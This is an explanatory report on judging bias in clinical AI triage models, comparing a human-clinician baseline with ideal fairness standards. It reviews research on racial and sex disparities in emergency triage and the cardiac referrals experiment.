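# Judging bias in clinical AI: comparison with human clinicians or with an ideal

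## Two standards for judging a clinical model's bias

A clinical AI model takes in information about a patient and returns a diagnosis, an estimate of risk or a recommendation about care. Researchers and regulators audit such models for bias by checking whether they treat patients differently because of race, sex or some other trait. An audit might find that a model misses four more sick patients per hundred in one group than in another. To judge that gap, someone must decide what to compare it with. One option is the nurses and doctors who make the same decision now, and who also treat groups differently. Another is an ideal in which a patient's identity makes no unjustified difference. A model can be less biased than the clinicians and still fall well short of the ideal, so the choice of comparison can decide whether it passes.

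Emergency triage is a good setting for studying that choice. Triage means sorting arriving patients by how urgently they need care. A nurse does this quickly, with little information, and records the result as a single number. A model can produce a number on the same scale, so the two answers at least have the same form.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Most US emergency departments triage with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale that runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5, the least. Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. Under the scale's official manual, the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), a nurse assigns a level by answering four questions in order.

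The nurse first checks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. A patient who does, such as one who has stopped breathing, gets level 1. Other patients generally get level 2 if their situation is high-risk, as with signs of a stroke or chest pain that could be a heart attack, or if they are newly confused or in severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many different types of resource the visit will use, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous fluids. Two or more mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs. An adult with a heart rate above 100 or blood oxygen below 92% may need a more urgent level than the resource count gave.

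The question about high risk leaves the most room for judgment, and nurses often get it wrong. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that found they were accurate at that step about 43% of the time. The question also separates level 2 from level 3, which can greatly affect how long a patient waits. At the Brazilian hospital studied in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018), patients at levels 1 and 2 got a room immediately, while patients at level 3 often waited hours.

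Unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales, the ESI sets no target waiting time for any level, so the consequences of a patient's level depend on local practice. Tsige, Nasir and colleagues (2024), in *Does Practice Match Protocol?*, paired patients at one New York hospital whose triage times fell within ten minutes of each other. In the 92 pairs that matched a level 2 patient with a level 3 patient, the median wait for a doctor or other provider was 35.5 minutes at level 2 and 60.5 minutes at level 3. But in about a third of those pairs, the level 3 patient was seen first. The convenience sample was small, but it suggests that a more urgent level makes a patient likely to be seen sooner without guaranteeing it.

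Nurses also assign level 3 often. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) found that nurses had put 61.4% of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California in level 3. The most common form of undertriage (giving a patient a less urgent level than the case warrants) in these records was a level 3 that should have been a level 2.

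Undertriage delays care more for some illnesses than for others. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, compared undertriaged patients with correctly triaged ones in the same hospital system. Among patients with bleeding around the brain who got an order for blood-pressure medication, those who were undertriaged waited 33.3 minutes longer for it. Undertriaged patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, waited 17.6 minutes longer for medication and 64 minutes longer for admission or transfer. For one major type of heart attack, triage level made almost no difference to the wait for a heart tracing, because nurses in these departments follow a protocol for ordering one quickly.

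### Disparity and bias

*Bias by Design?* (2025) lists competing definitions of "bias" in a table and concludes that the AI field has no standard one. For comparing models with clinicians, the most important distinction is between a disparity and a bias. A disparity is a measured difference in decisions or outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Bias is the part of a disparity that comes from the decision maker, who either treats equal cases unequally or errs more for one group.

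Suppose a hospital's records show that nurses put 25% of White patients and 20% of Black patients in triage level 1 or 2. This disparity may reflect bias, if nurses take the same chest pain less seriously in Black patients. It may also arise because the White patients are older and have more heart attacks, or because the Black patients have less access to a family doctor and so come to the emergency department more often with minor complaints. Unequal access to a family doctor would be a real inequality in the health system, but the triage nurse would not have created it.

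Bias can also exist without a difference in triage levels. If the Black patients at this hospital arrive sicker on average and nurses still put 20% of each group in the urgent levels, nurses are undertriaging more Black patients even though the records show no disparity. The presence or absence of a raw difference between groups is therefore a poor guide to bias.

### The two standards

Under the human-baseline standard, an auditor asks whether a model is less biased than the clinicians who now make the decision. Under the ideal standard, the auditor compares the model with a target of no unjustified difference between groups, however biased clinicians are. The ideal standard is closer to how researchers usually define fairness. *Fairness in AI for healthcare* finds a common idea in their definitions, which is that a model is unfair if belonging to a marginalized group leads to unjustifiable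 differences in outcomes.

Both standards are harder to apply than they sound. The human baseline, for example, varies between hospitals. Sax and colleagues found that rates of undertriage varied threefold across the 21 departments in the 5.3 million visits. If bias varies nearly as much as accuracy does, the same model could be less biased than the nurses at one hospital and more biased than those at another.

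The ideal standard also has a weakness, because an audit can measure a difference between groups but can't settle whether it is "unjustified". In its handbook, the Emergency Nurses Association instructs nurses to give level 2 to a pregnant or recently pregnant patient whose systolic blood pressure is above 150, even with no other symptoms. A model that follows this rule will produce a difference between the sexes that few people would call bias. Differences by race are harder to judge. The same handbook gives a maternal death rate of 23.8 per 100,000 live births in the United States, and 55.3 among Black women. If a model therefore gave a Black mother's headache a more urgent level than a White mother's, one clinician could call that good use of evidence and another could call it unequal treatment.

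### What "ideal" can mean

People who agree on the ideal standard may still measure fairness differently. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on models that predict a patient's condition or outcome and counted 63 fairness metrics, only 19 of which were designed for health care. Three meanings of fairness matter most for triage.

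One standard is that the model should give the same answer when only the patient's identity changes. An auditor submits a case of chest pain in a White man, then the same case in a Black man, and compares the triage levels the model assigns. Computer scientists call this idea counterfactual fairness. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct level to run the test. For the same reason, a model that assigns level 5 to every case of chest pain would pass.

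Another meaning is equal error rates. The model should miss the same share of urgent patients in each group, and raise false alarms for the same share of those who are not urgent. A model can give identical answers to identical cases and still fail this standard. For example, pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, are less accurate on darker skin, so a model that applies the same cut-off to every oximeter reading can miss more of the Black patients who are short of oxygen.

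Checking for equal error rates also requires a record of which patients were truly urgent. Such records come largely from clinicians, so human bias can enter the ideal standard too. Matos and colleagues point out that using any metric of this type means accepting the existing records as a fair reference. If doctors under-diagnosed a condition in one group, the missed patients are recorded as healthy, and a model that repeats the doctors' mistake looks accurate.

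The remaining meaning is equal calibration, which requires a given risk score to correspond to the same actual risk in each group. If a model assigns a 20% risk of critical illness to 100 White patients and 100 Black patients, about 20 in each group should turn out to be critically ill.

A score generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration when one group is ill more often than the other. A calibrated score must average to the true rate of illness in each group, so the group with more illness gets higher scores overall. Unless the score is perfect, some people in that group who are not ill also get higher scores, so a single cut-off tends to produce more false alarms in that group and more missed cases in the other.

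*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a proof for average scores, and the algebra is short. Let p be the share of a group that is ill, y the average score of its ill members and x the average score of the rest. Calibration then forces

x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p)

If a model's scores are calibrated in both groups and the ill members of each average 0.6, the healthy members must average 0.10 in a group where 20% are ill and about 0.04 in a group where 10% are ill. The averages for healthy people can match only if the groups have the same rate of illness, or if the model makes no mistakes and gives every ill person a score of 1.

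*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the same two exceptions, equal base rates or perfect separation of the two outcomes, and neither is guaranteed for a triage model. But the conflict can be partly avoided. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a designer can keep the scores calibrated and separately make the yes-or-no recommendations satisfy equal error rates, and demonstrates this on COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Auditors still have to specify which ideal they are using when they report that a model falls short of it.

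### The size of a gap and the level of error

In an invented example, 100 White and 100 Black patients all truly need level 1 or 2, and we count how many of them the nurses and two models miss.

| Decision maker | White patients missed | Black patients missed | Gap | Total missed of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 10 | 16 | 6 | 26 |
| Model A | 8 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Model B | 14 | 14 | 0 | 28 |

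Model A misses fewer patients than the nurses in both groups and narrows the gap between the groups from six patients to four, so it passes the human-baseline standard. It fails the ideal standard, taken as equal error rates, because it still misses more Black patients than White ones. Model B has no gap, so it passes both standards. Yet it misses six more White patients and two more Black patients than Model A, and more patients in total than the nurses.

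Both standards, as defined, measure only the gap between the groups' error rates, which is separate from the level of error. A very poor model that missed 30 White and 34 Black patients would also have a smaller gap than the nurses. Anyone using either standard needs each group's error rate as well as the difference between them.

Model B is plausible. In *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction*, a 2022 brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), Stephen Pfohl, Agata Foryciarz and Nigam Shah describe using three large sets of patient data to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. They found that techniques for shrinking the differences between groups could make the predictions worse for everyone. That result concerns adjustments to the algorithm, whereas an oximeter that read dark skin correctly would close a gap by removing errors, without making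 results worse for anyone.

Model A can be criticized too. Matos and colleagues warn that when every group gains from a model but one gains less, that group may be the first to lose its benefit as the model's performance declines over time. They favor a minimum acceptable performance for every group over parity regardless of the consequences. Whether Model A meets that standard depends on whether 12 misses in 100 is tolerable, which can't be settled by comparing it with the nurses' 16.

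The table leaves out false alarms. A model that gave every patient level 2 would miss nobody and show no gap, but it would make triage useless. The table also doesn't account for chance. With only 100 patients in each group, the margin of error on model A's four-point gap is about eight points either way, so a real study of this size could not distinguish that gap from the nurses' gap or from zero.

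### What each kind of evidence can measure

Hospital records cover millions of real decisions, so they are the best source for measuring disparities in human triage. They are weaker evidence that bias caused those disparities, because patients in different groups arrive with different illnesses and the records omit much of what the nurse saw.

Experiments deal with that problem by holding the case fixed. Researchers give clinicians vignettes (written or filmed patient cases) and vary only the patient's identity, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from identity. However, the clinicians know that no real patient is waiting, and may take more care than they would on a night shift. A counterfactual audit runs the same test on a model, far more cheaply. The auditor counts how often the answer changes when the patient's identity changes, and has to allow for how often it changes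 when the same prompt is repeated. Neither method measures error unless the cases have a known correct answer.

For error rates, researchers compare triage decisions with what later happened to the patients. This method can miss mistakes. Sax and colleagues identified undertriage largely from the treatments patients later received, but a patient whose heart attack nobody noticed would not have received the treatment that marks the mistake. Tests that give clinicians and a model the same cases come closest to what the human-baseline standard requires, because both sets of answers are in the same units. Trials of clinicians working with a model instead measure the final decision, after a nurse has accepted or overruled the model's advice.

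## What hospital records show about human triage

In most studies of US hospital records, nurses gave Black patients less urgent triage levels than White patients with similar complaints. The average difference is usually a small fraction of a level. Results are less consistent among studies that check whether the assigned level was correct, and one found a large gap in the opposite direction.

### Levels for the same complaint

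Schrader and Lewis (2013) compared 4,210 pairs of Black and White patients at one urban academic hospital. According to NEJM Clinician, the patients in each pair had the same complaint and matched on age, sex, insurance, time of arrival, other illnesses, abnormal vital signs and disposition (roughly, whether the hospital admitted them or sent them home). Boley and colleagues (2022) note in *Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* that nurses rated the Black patients as less urgent and that they waited longer than the White patients.

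Unequal access to other care is one possible explanation for such gaps. The Veterans Affairs (VA) health system, which treats former members of the US armed forces, offers a partial test because eligible veterans have equal access to it. In *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores*, Vigil, Alcock and colleagues (2015) analyzed 359,642 visits to 22 VA emergency departments by patients with inflammatory or musculoskeletal conditions. Nurses put 53.6% of Black veterans' visits in the two least urgent levels, against 45.3% of White veterans' visits. The odds of being placed in those levels were 1.39 times as high for Black veterans' visits as for White veterans' visits, a figure known as the odds ratio.

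Vigil and colleagues then controlled for age, heart rate, breathing rate, reported pain and substance-use diagnoses, and for differences among the 774 nurses. The remaining gap between Black and White patients was 0.08 of a level among men and 0.03 among women. A gap of 0.08 would result if nurses put 8 in every 100 Black men one level lower than similar White men and treated the rest alike.

The controls also changed which group had the largest gap. Asian veterans had a higher raw odds ratio (1.47) than Black veterans, but in the full model the gap for Asian men was less than half the gap for Black men.

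Two studies by Joseph and colleagues looked only at complaints that can signal a serious condition. Joseph, Landry and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores*, studied one academic emergency department in the Northeast. Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, repeated the analysis on 249,829 visits to seven departments in another hospital network. The table gives the average triage level for Black patients minus the average for White patients, so a positive number means nurses rated Black patients as less urgent.

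| Complaint | One department (2022) | Seven departments (2023) | Seven departments, patients under 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Abdominal pain | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Nausea or vomiting | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Falls | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The gap was smaller in the seven departments for every complaint, and it disappeared for shortness of breath. Hispanic patients fared worse there than Black patients, with gaps relative to White patients of 0.13 for chest pain and 0.09 for shortness of breath. Asian patients had a clear gap only for falls.

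These averages can matter despite looking tiny, because most patients with these complaints get level 2 or level 3, and which of the two they get can determine who gets the next bed. Across the five complaints in the 2023 study, nurses put 27.6% of White patients, 23.3% of Black patients and 18.7% of Hispanic patients in levels 1 and 2.

Age explains some of this. The median White patient in the 2023 study was 56 and the median Black patient was 41, and falls are more dangerous for older people. Among patients under 50, the gap for falls was half as large, while the gap for chest pain barely changed. Joseph and colleagues argue that age is an unlikely explanation because earlier research found that nurses tend to undertriage older patients. This argument is weak, since nurses could give older patients more urgent levels on average and still underestimate how ill they are. The results for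 patients under 50 are better evidence about the role of age.

*Racial Disparities in Triage Acuity and Time to Provider in Adult Patients* (2026), a smaller study, covers 854 adults at one hospital who had fever, a complaint for which vital signs are especially informative. After adjustment for temperature, blood oxygen, blood pressure and other factors, Black patients had 0.6 times the odds of getting level 2 rather than level 3. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

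### How matching works

Comparing averages for one complaint leaves many other differences between the groups, and matching controls for more of them. Boley and colleagues used exact matching, the strictest form, at a hospital in St. Paul, Minnesota. They compared only Black and White patients who had the same sex, age band, insurance type, complaint category, arrival period and presence or absence of an abnormal vital sign. Nurses gave triage levels 1 to 3 to 59.8% of the Black patients and 67.0% of the White patients.

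With only six characteristics, 18% of the Black patients' visits had no exact match. Adding more characteristics would have excluded more people. Propensity matching avoids this by combining many characteristics into one number.

Researchers fit a statistical model that uses the other information in a patient's record to estimate the probability that the patient belongs to one group rather than the other, called the propensity score. For example, a 30-year-old with chest pain and public insurance might have a 40% predicted chance of being Black rather than White. The researchers then pair each Black patient with a White patient who has nearly the same score, and drop anyone without a close match.

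Two people with the same score can still differ in age or complaint, because different combinations of traits can produce the same probability. The method is meant to make the two groups similar overall, so the researchers first check that the groups' ages, complaints and other characteristics match on average. They then compare how often nurses gave each group an urgent level.

*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) applies this method to 339,400 visits to one children's emergency department, adjusting for complaint, insurance, neighborhood deprivation and other illnesses. Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions* (2025) gives two sets of odds ratios for hospital admission, one adjusted for facts about the patient and the other also adjusted for facts about the visit. Comparing them shows how much of a disparity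 disappears after adjustment for details such as the reason for the visit. Neither set can account for unrecorded factors, such as how ill a patient looked.

### Where the rules leave room for judgment

Romero Milà and colleagues (February 2026) combined propensity matching with a version of the ESI's rules written as computer code. They used data from 1.4 million encounters to compare the nurses' levels with the rule-based ones, and found that the gaps between groups were concentrated among patients whom the rules classed as lower risk.

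A plausible explanation is that nurses give some patients the benefit of the doubt more readily than others. If a patient's blood oxygen is dangerously low, the nurse has little choice about the triage level. If the vital signs look normal, the nurse can still choose a more urgent level because the patient seems unwell, and may do so more often for White patients. But the nurse may also have noticed something real that the code could not use, so a difference from the rules is not necessarily a mistake.

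Other studies fit the idea that discretion matters. Meredith and Acosta (2022), in *Are there racial disparities in triage scoring*, review two analyses of a national survey in which non-White patients were more likely to get less urgent triage levels. In one analysis, of children with fever, fever was the only predictor of triage level among those aged 0 and 1, and race made no detectable difference. The ESI has specific fever criteria for young children, so nurses have less to decide.

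*Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* (Carreras Tartak, Grossestreuer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 93,728 encounters at a Boston hospital. Staff can call for two kinds of urgent evaluation. A "trigger" requires an objective sign, such as an abnormal vital sign or stroke symptoms, while a "priority assessment" can rest on a staff member's concern. Compared with White patients, Black patients had 0.88 times the odds of a trigger and 0.72 times the odds of a priority assessment. Patients who preferred a language other than English had no significant gap in triggers overall, but had 0.85 times the odds of a priority assessment.

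The remaining gap in triggers could mean that staff applied even the objective criteria unevenly, or that fewer Black patients met them. Nurses also differ in how they use their discretion. In the VA study, differences between nurses accounted for 21% of the variation in triage levels, compared with 13% for patient characteristics.

### Scoring nurses against what patients needed

A less urgent level is a mistake only if the patient needed a more urgent one. Sax and colleagues tried to measure mistakes directly in their 5.3 million adult visits. A team of doctors and nurses listed treatments and events that mark critical illness. If a level 3 patient later needed a breathing machine, for example, the visit counted as undertriage. If a level 2 or 3 patient used fewer than two types of resource, it counted as overtriage. When clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing these classifications,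 their judgments matched 96% of them.

Undertriage occurred in 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of White patients' visits. After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses, hospital and other factors, the risk was 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients. Hispanic and Asian patients had almost the same adjusted risk as White patients. In the 2023 study by Joseph and colleagues, by contrast, Hispanic patients had the largest gaps in triage level.

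Black patients also had a 4.6% higher adjusted risk of overtriage. If nurses simply took Black patients less seriously, we would expect more undertriage and less overtriage. Nurses may instead have made more errors in both directions when triaging Black patients. Or doctors may have ordered fewer tests for some Black patients, which would make a correct triage level look too urgent under these definitions.

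The evidence on sex shows how triage levels and errors can diverge. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025), a propensity-matched study of adults, found that men were more likely than women to get an urgent level. *Patient sex, racial and ethnic disparities in emergency department triage* (Patel, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examined sex and race together in 186,840 visits to three departments in the Southeast. After adjustment for complaint, age and other illnesses, nurses were less likely to give level 1 or 2 to White women than to White men. Non-White and Hispanic women were generally the least likely to get those levels.

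These results suggest bias against women, but in the California data undertriage was more common among men (3.7% of visits) than women (3.0%), and women's adjusted risk of undertriage was 19% lower. Men could get more urgent triage levels and still have more undertriage if more of them arrive critically ill.

That possibility also limits what we can conclude from the undertriage figures. Sax and colleagues compared undertriaged visits with correctly triaged ones, many of which involved patients who were not critically ill. Equal error rates, as defined earlier, concern the share of urgent patients whom nurses miss. If men are critically ill more often, they can have more undertriage per visit even when nurses miss the same share of critically ill men and women.

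### Conflicting results for children

Sax and colleagues later applied a similar method to 1,016,816 visits by children to 21 departments in the same hospital system. According to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage*, nurses chose the correct level in 34.1% of visits, too urgent a level in 58.5%, and a level that was not urgent enough in 7.4%. Nurses were more likely to undertriage Black and Hispanic children than White children, although the gap for Hispanic patients had not appeared among adults.

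The definition of need calls for some caution. Events that could mark a child as high-need included an order for a skeletal survey, a set of X-rays used to look for signs of child abuse, and a social work consultation during a visit of at least two hours. If doctors suspect abuse more readily in some families, those children will appear to have needed a more urgent triage level, even if the nurse judged their medical condition correctly.

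Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, studied 78,411 visits for mental and behavioral health problems at 15 emergency departments in the PECARN pediatric research network. They had enough information to score 74,564 of the visits. Before adjustment, undertriage rates were nearly the same, at 8.1% of visits for Hispanic children, 8.3% for Black children and 8.5% for White children. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage rather than correct triage were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children and 1.28 times as high for Black children as for White children.

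The raw counts give odds ratios of 1.00 and 1.02 for the same comparison, so the gap appears only after adjustment. Hoffmann and colleagues adjusted for the hospital, among other things. If Hispanic and Black children more often went to hospitals where undertriage was rare, they could have the same overall undertriage rate as White children while doing worse within each hospital. The gap within hospitals matters more for judging a model that one of those hospitals plans to use.

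The overtriage figures are less reliable. The ESI handbook recommends level 2 for children who are a danger to themselves or others, but the data did not include this information. A nurse who correctly gave level 2 to a suicidal child with normal vital signs could therefore appear to have overtriaged the child.

*Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine* (Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain, 2025) reports the clearest reverse result, from one pediatric trauma center. A visit counted as undertriage if a child assigned triage level 4 or 5 was later admitted or given oxygen, intravenous drugs or nebulized drugs. Compared with Black children, White children had 2.1 times the adjusted odds of undertriage and Hispanic children had 1.7 times the odds.

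The next table shows the adjusted results relative to White patients. Numbers above 1 mean more undertriage than among White patients. The first row contains relative risks and the others contain odds ratios.

| Study | Patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sax and colleagues | Adults, 21 departments | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Children with behavioral problems, 15 departments | 1.28 | 1.46 |
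| Berkowitz and colleagues | Children, one trauma center | About 0.5 | About 0.8 |

The link between language and undertriage is more consistent among children than among adults. Children whose families preferred Spanish had 1.3 times the odds of undertriage in one of the table's two studies of children and 1.6 times the odds in the other. In the adult data from California, patients whose primary language was not English had a 5% lower risk of undertriage.

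### What records cannot settle

The most obvious problem is unrecorded severity. Vigil and colleagues acknowledge that vital signs probably do not capture how ill a patient is overall. Two people can arrive with chest pain and the same heart rate, one sweating and gray and the other chatting with a relative. A nurse should treat them differently, but they may look identical in the data.

Patients also come to the emergency department for different reasons. In the seven departments that Joseph and colleagues studied, patients with chest pain who had no primary care doctor in the hospital network got triage levels that were 0.08 less urgent on average than those of patients who had one. The gap between Black and White patients with chest pain was about the same size. White patients were more likely to have such a doctor, so part of the racial gap could arise because patients without one more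 often come in with milder pain, or because the nurse can't see their medical history. The VA study makes unequal access less likely to explain the whole gap, but it cannot show that Black and White veterans arrived equally ill.

The recorded complaint can also reflect bias, because it depends on how staff write it down. Suppose a nurse hears two similar accounts of chest tightness and records one as "chest pain" and the other as "anxiety". A study of chest pain would include only the first patient. If nurses recorded such accounts as "anxiety" more often for Black patients, the study would leave out some of the patients they took least seriously and would underestimate the bias.

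Adjustment can hide bias in the same way. Schrader and Lewis matched patients on disposition, which doctors decide after triage. If a nurse underrates the urgency of a Black patient's condition, and the doctor follows the nurse's lead and wrongly sends the patient home, matching on disposition would pair this patient with a White patient who was well enough to go home. The nurse's low rating would then look fair. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* has a related problem because it adjusts for diagnoses, which doctors usually make after triage.

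Adjusting for triage level can hide bias in studies of waiting time. At the Boston hospital, the median Black patient waited 31 minutes for a doctor and the median White patient waited 24. After Carreras Tartak and colleagues adjusted for triage level, age and sex, the difference was 3.2 minutes. If bias affected the triage levels, the adjusted difference leaves out some of the delay it caused. Boley and colleagues avoided this problem by treating triage level as an outcome. At their hospital, the nurse chose the level and decided at the same time whether to send the patient to a "fast track" area for simpler cases, so the same bias could affect both decisions.

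Their results also show why waiting time is a poor measure of triage quality. Black patients in St. Paul waited about 3.5 minutes less than matched White patients, even though nurses rated them as less urgent. Nurses had sent more of them to the fast track, where beds opened up sooner but a physician assistant or nurse practitioner usually provided the care.

Looking at later treatment does not fully solve these problems, because doctors choose that treatment and may be biased too. Joseph and colleagues measured the intensity of doctors' work in the units US insurers use to value medical services. In their 2022 study, White patients with chest pain received more intensive care than Black patients, averaging 3.56 units compared with 3.35. In 2023 the order reversed, with averages of 3.55 units for White patients and 4.32 for Black patients.

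The 2023 result suggests that nurses underrated Black patients who turned out to need more care. The 2022 result could mean that White patients really were sicker, or that doctors shared the nurses' bias. Treatment can also reflect how a patient's condition changes in the waiting room. In the California data, a common sign of undertriage was an injection of concentrated sugar solution, often in patients who took drugs that lower blood sugar. Some of these patients may have been stable at triage and deteriorated later. A group that waits longer has more time to deteriorate, which could make its triage look worse than it was.

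It is hard to explain away every gap in hospital records, particularly the chest pain gaps that persist among younger patients, but the records do not isolate the effect of a patient's race on the nurse. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) gives this uncertainty as a reason for studying triage with standardized cases.

### Choosing a number for the human baseline

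A model that rates Black patients with chest pain as 0.10 of a level less urgent than White patients would be less biased than the nurses in the 2022 study by Joseph and colleagues, whose gap was 0.16, but more biased than the nurses in the 2023 study, whose gap was 0.07. Both studies examined the same complaint and used the same triage scale and nearly the same method, so whether the model is better or worse than nurses depends on which hospitals supply the baseline.

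The choice of group and measure matters just as much. A model that undertriaged Black and White children equally would remove a gap against Black children in the PECARN hospitals and a gap against White children at the trauma center that Berkowitz and colleagues studied. For adult women, a baseline based on triage levels and one based on undertriage can show bias in opposite directions. The claim that a model is "less biased than nurses" therefore means little unless it specifies the nurses and the type of bias. A hospital that wants to apply the human-baseline standard would need to measure its own nurses, on the same patients and with the same definition of error that it uses for the model, rather than rely on a national average.

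## Experiments that vary the patient's identity for human clinicians

In a vignette experiment, researchers write versions of a case that differ only in the patient's apparent race or sex, so the Black and White patients are equally ill. They then randomly assign which version each clinician sees.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 nurses to watch a White actor describe chest pain and another 100 to watch a Black actor follow the same script, with the same vital signs on the screen. If the first group chooses triage level 2 more often, the severity of the case can't be the reason. The nurses' own habits are also an unlikely reason, since random assignment tends to spread cautious and relaxed nurses evenly. The remaining explanations are chance, the actor's race, or something else about the actor.

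If the case also has a known correct level, the researchers can count mistakes directly instead of inferring them from later treatment.

### Triage nurses and simulated patients

*Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities*, presented in May 2026 at the annual meeting of the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine, tested whether the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels that nurses assign vary with the patient's race or ethnicity. The researchers filmed four cases three times each, with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and took the correct levels from the ESI handbook. Each nurse saw one version of each case. 191 nurses from five emergency departments gave 721 ratings. They undertriaged Hispanic actors in 24% of ratings, Black actors in 22% and White actors in 18%.

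If identity had no effect, differences at least that large would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.48 in a simple comparison of the three percentages). The researchers also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the actor's sex, the difficulty of each case, and differences between nurses and between hospitals. In that model, the odds of undertriage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic actors as for White actors, with a plausible range of 1.002 to 2.82. For Black actors, the odds were 1.53 times as high as for White actors, with a plausible range of 0.91 to 2.56.

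An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the Hispanic result passes the usual statistical test by two thousandths and the Black result fails it. This is weak evidence that nurses undertriage Hispanic patients, and weaker evidence that they undertriage Black patients. It is not evidence that nurses treat Black patients equally, because the range for Black patients extends to 2.56, which is consistent with serious bias.

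The experiment can't provide a usable human baseline either. If nurses undertriage 18% of White patients, the range for Hispanic patients is 18% to roughly 38%, so a model that undertriaged 18% of White patients and 25% of Hispanic patients might be much better or much worse than the nurses.

In their other answers, the nurses sent actors of each group to similar places, such as a treatment room or the waiting room, but judged 37% of Hispanic actors very likely to need admission, compared with 48% of Black and 49% of White actors. That fits with undertriage of Hispanic patients, who also had the largest gaps in triage level in the seven departments Joseph and colleagues studied.

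A larger experiment, published in 2023, gave clearer results. Each of 1,563 emergency physicians, trainees and nurses assessed a single case of chest pain, shown with one of eight patient images that varied in sex and ethnic appearance. They chose a priority level from 1, for immediate treatment, to 5, for a patient who could wait up to two hours. They put 58% of White patients and 47% of Black patients in the two most urgent levels, and the true gap could plausibly be between 4 and 18 percentage points. Patients of North African and Southeast Asian appearance got ratings close to those of White patients.

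The gap between the sexes was slightly larger, at 62% for men and 49% for women. It is also harder to judge, because heart disease is more common in men than in women of the same age. A clinician who treats a man's chest pain as more urgent may be using real medical information.

### Cardiac referrals and a misread odds ratio

In the most famous experiment on clinicians, *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) recruited 720 primary care physicians at two professional meetings. Each physician watched a filmed interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain, saw test results, and decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it. The researchers combined two races, two sexes, two ages, two levels of risk, three types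 of pain and three stress-test results to make 144 versions of the case, and showed each version to five physicians.

The physicians referred 90.6% of White patients and 84.7% of Black patients. By coincidence, the figures for men and women were the same: 90.6% and 84.7%. Schulman and colleagues reported both differences as an odds ratio of 0.6, which the press widely took to mean "40% less likely". The mistake is easy to see once the odds are written out:

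White patients: 90.6 / 9.4 = 9.6

Black patients: 84.7 / 15.3 = 5.5

Odds ratio: 5.5 / 9.6 = 0.57, or about 0.6

Risk ratio: 84.7 / 90.6 = 0.93

The risk ratio, which compares the percentages directly, shows that physicians referred Black patients about 7% less often. An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio only when the event is rare, but these physicians referred nearly everyone.

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published this correction in the same journal five months later. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999), they had two further complaints. The whole difference came from Black women, whom physicians had referred 78% of the time, compared with 91% for White men, White women and Black men. The original article also wrongly implied that catheterization was always the best care. California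 Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* noted at the time that the authors and the journal's editors agreed that the odds ratios were confusing. By then the White House had held meetings about the findings.

The correction makes the result smaller and narrower, but a substantial gap remains. Physicians declined to refer about 22% of Black women, compared with 9% of White men. The risk ratio also depends on which outcome we count. For Black patients as a whole, it is 0.93 for being referred and 1.6 for not being referred, which sound like very different amounts of bias. The gap is about six percentage points for either outcome, so it is a safer measure for comparing clinicians with a model.

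A more basic weakness is that the experiment had eight actors, one for each combination of race, sex and age, so the result for Black women depends on two people. If physicians reacted to how one of them delivered her lines, that would look like an effect of race and sex in the data. Schulman and colleagues gave the actors identical gowns, scripts and hand movements, and asked physicians to rate each patient's personality on a ten-item scale. Adjusting for those ratings did not change the main results, which makes an actor effect less likely, though the scale can't measure everything about a person on film.

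Physicians also rated Black men's socioeconomic status lower than White men's, by 0.78 on a scale from −3 to 3, although actors of the same age had the same job and type of insurance. If a doctor treats a Black patient worse because he assumes she is poor, her race has led to worse treatment, even if some people would describe the resulting gap as class bias.

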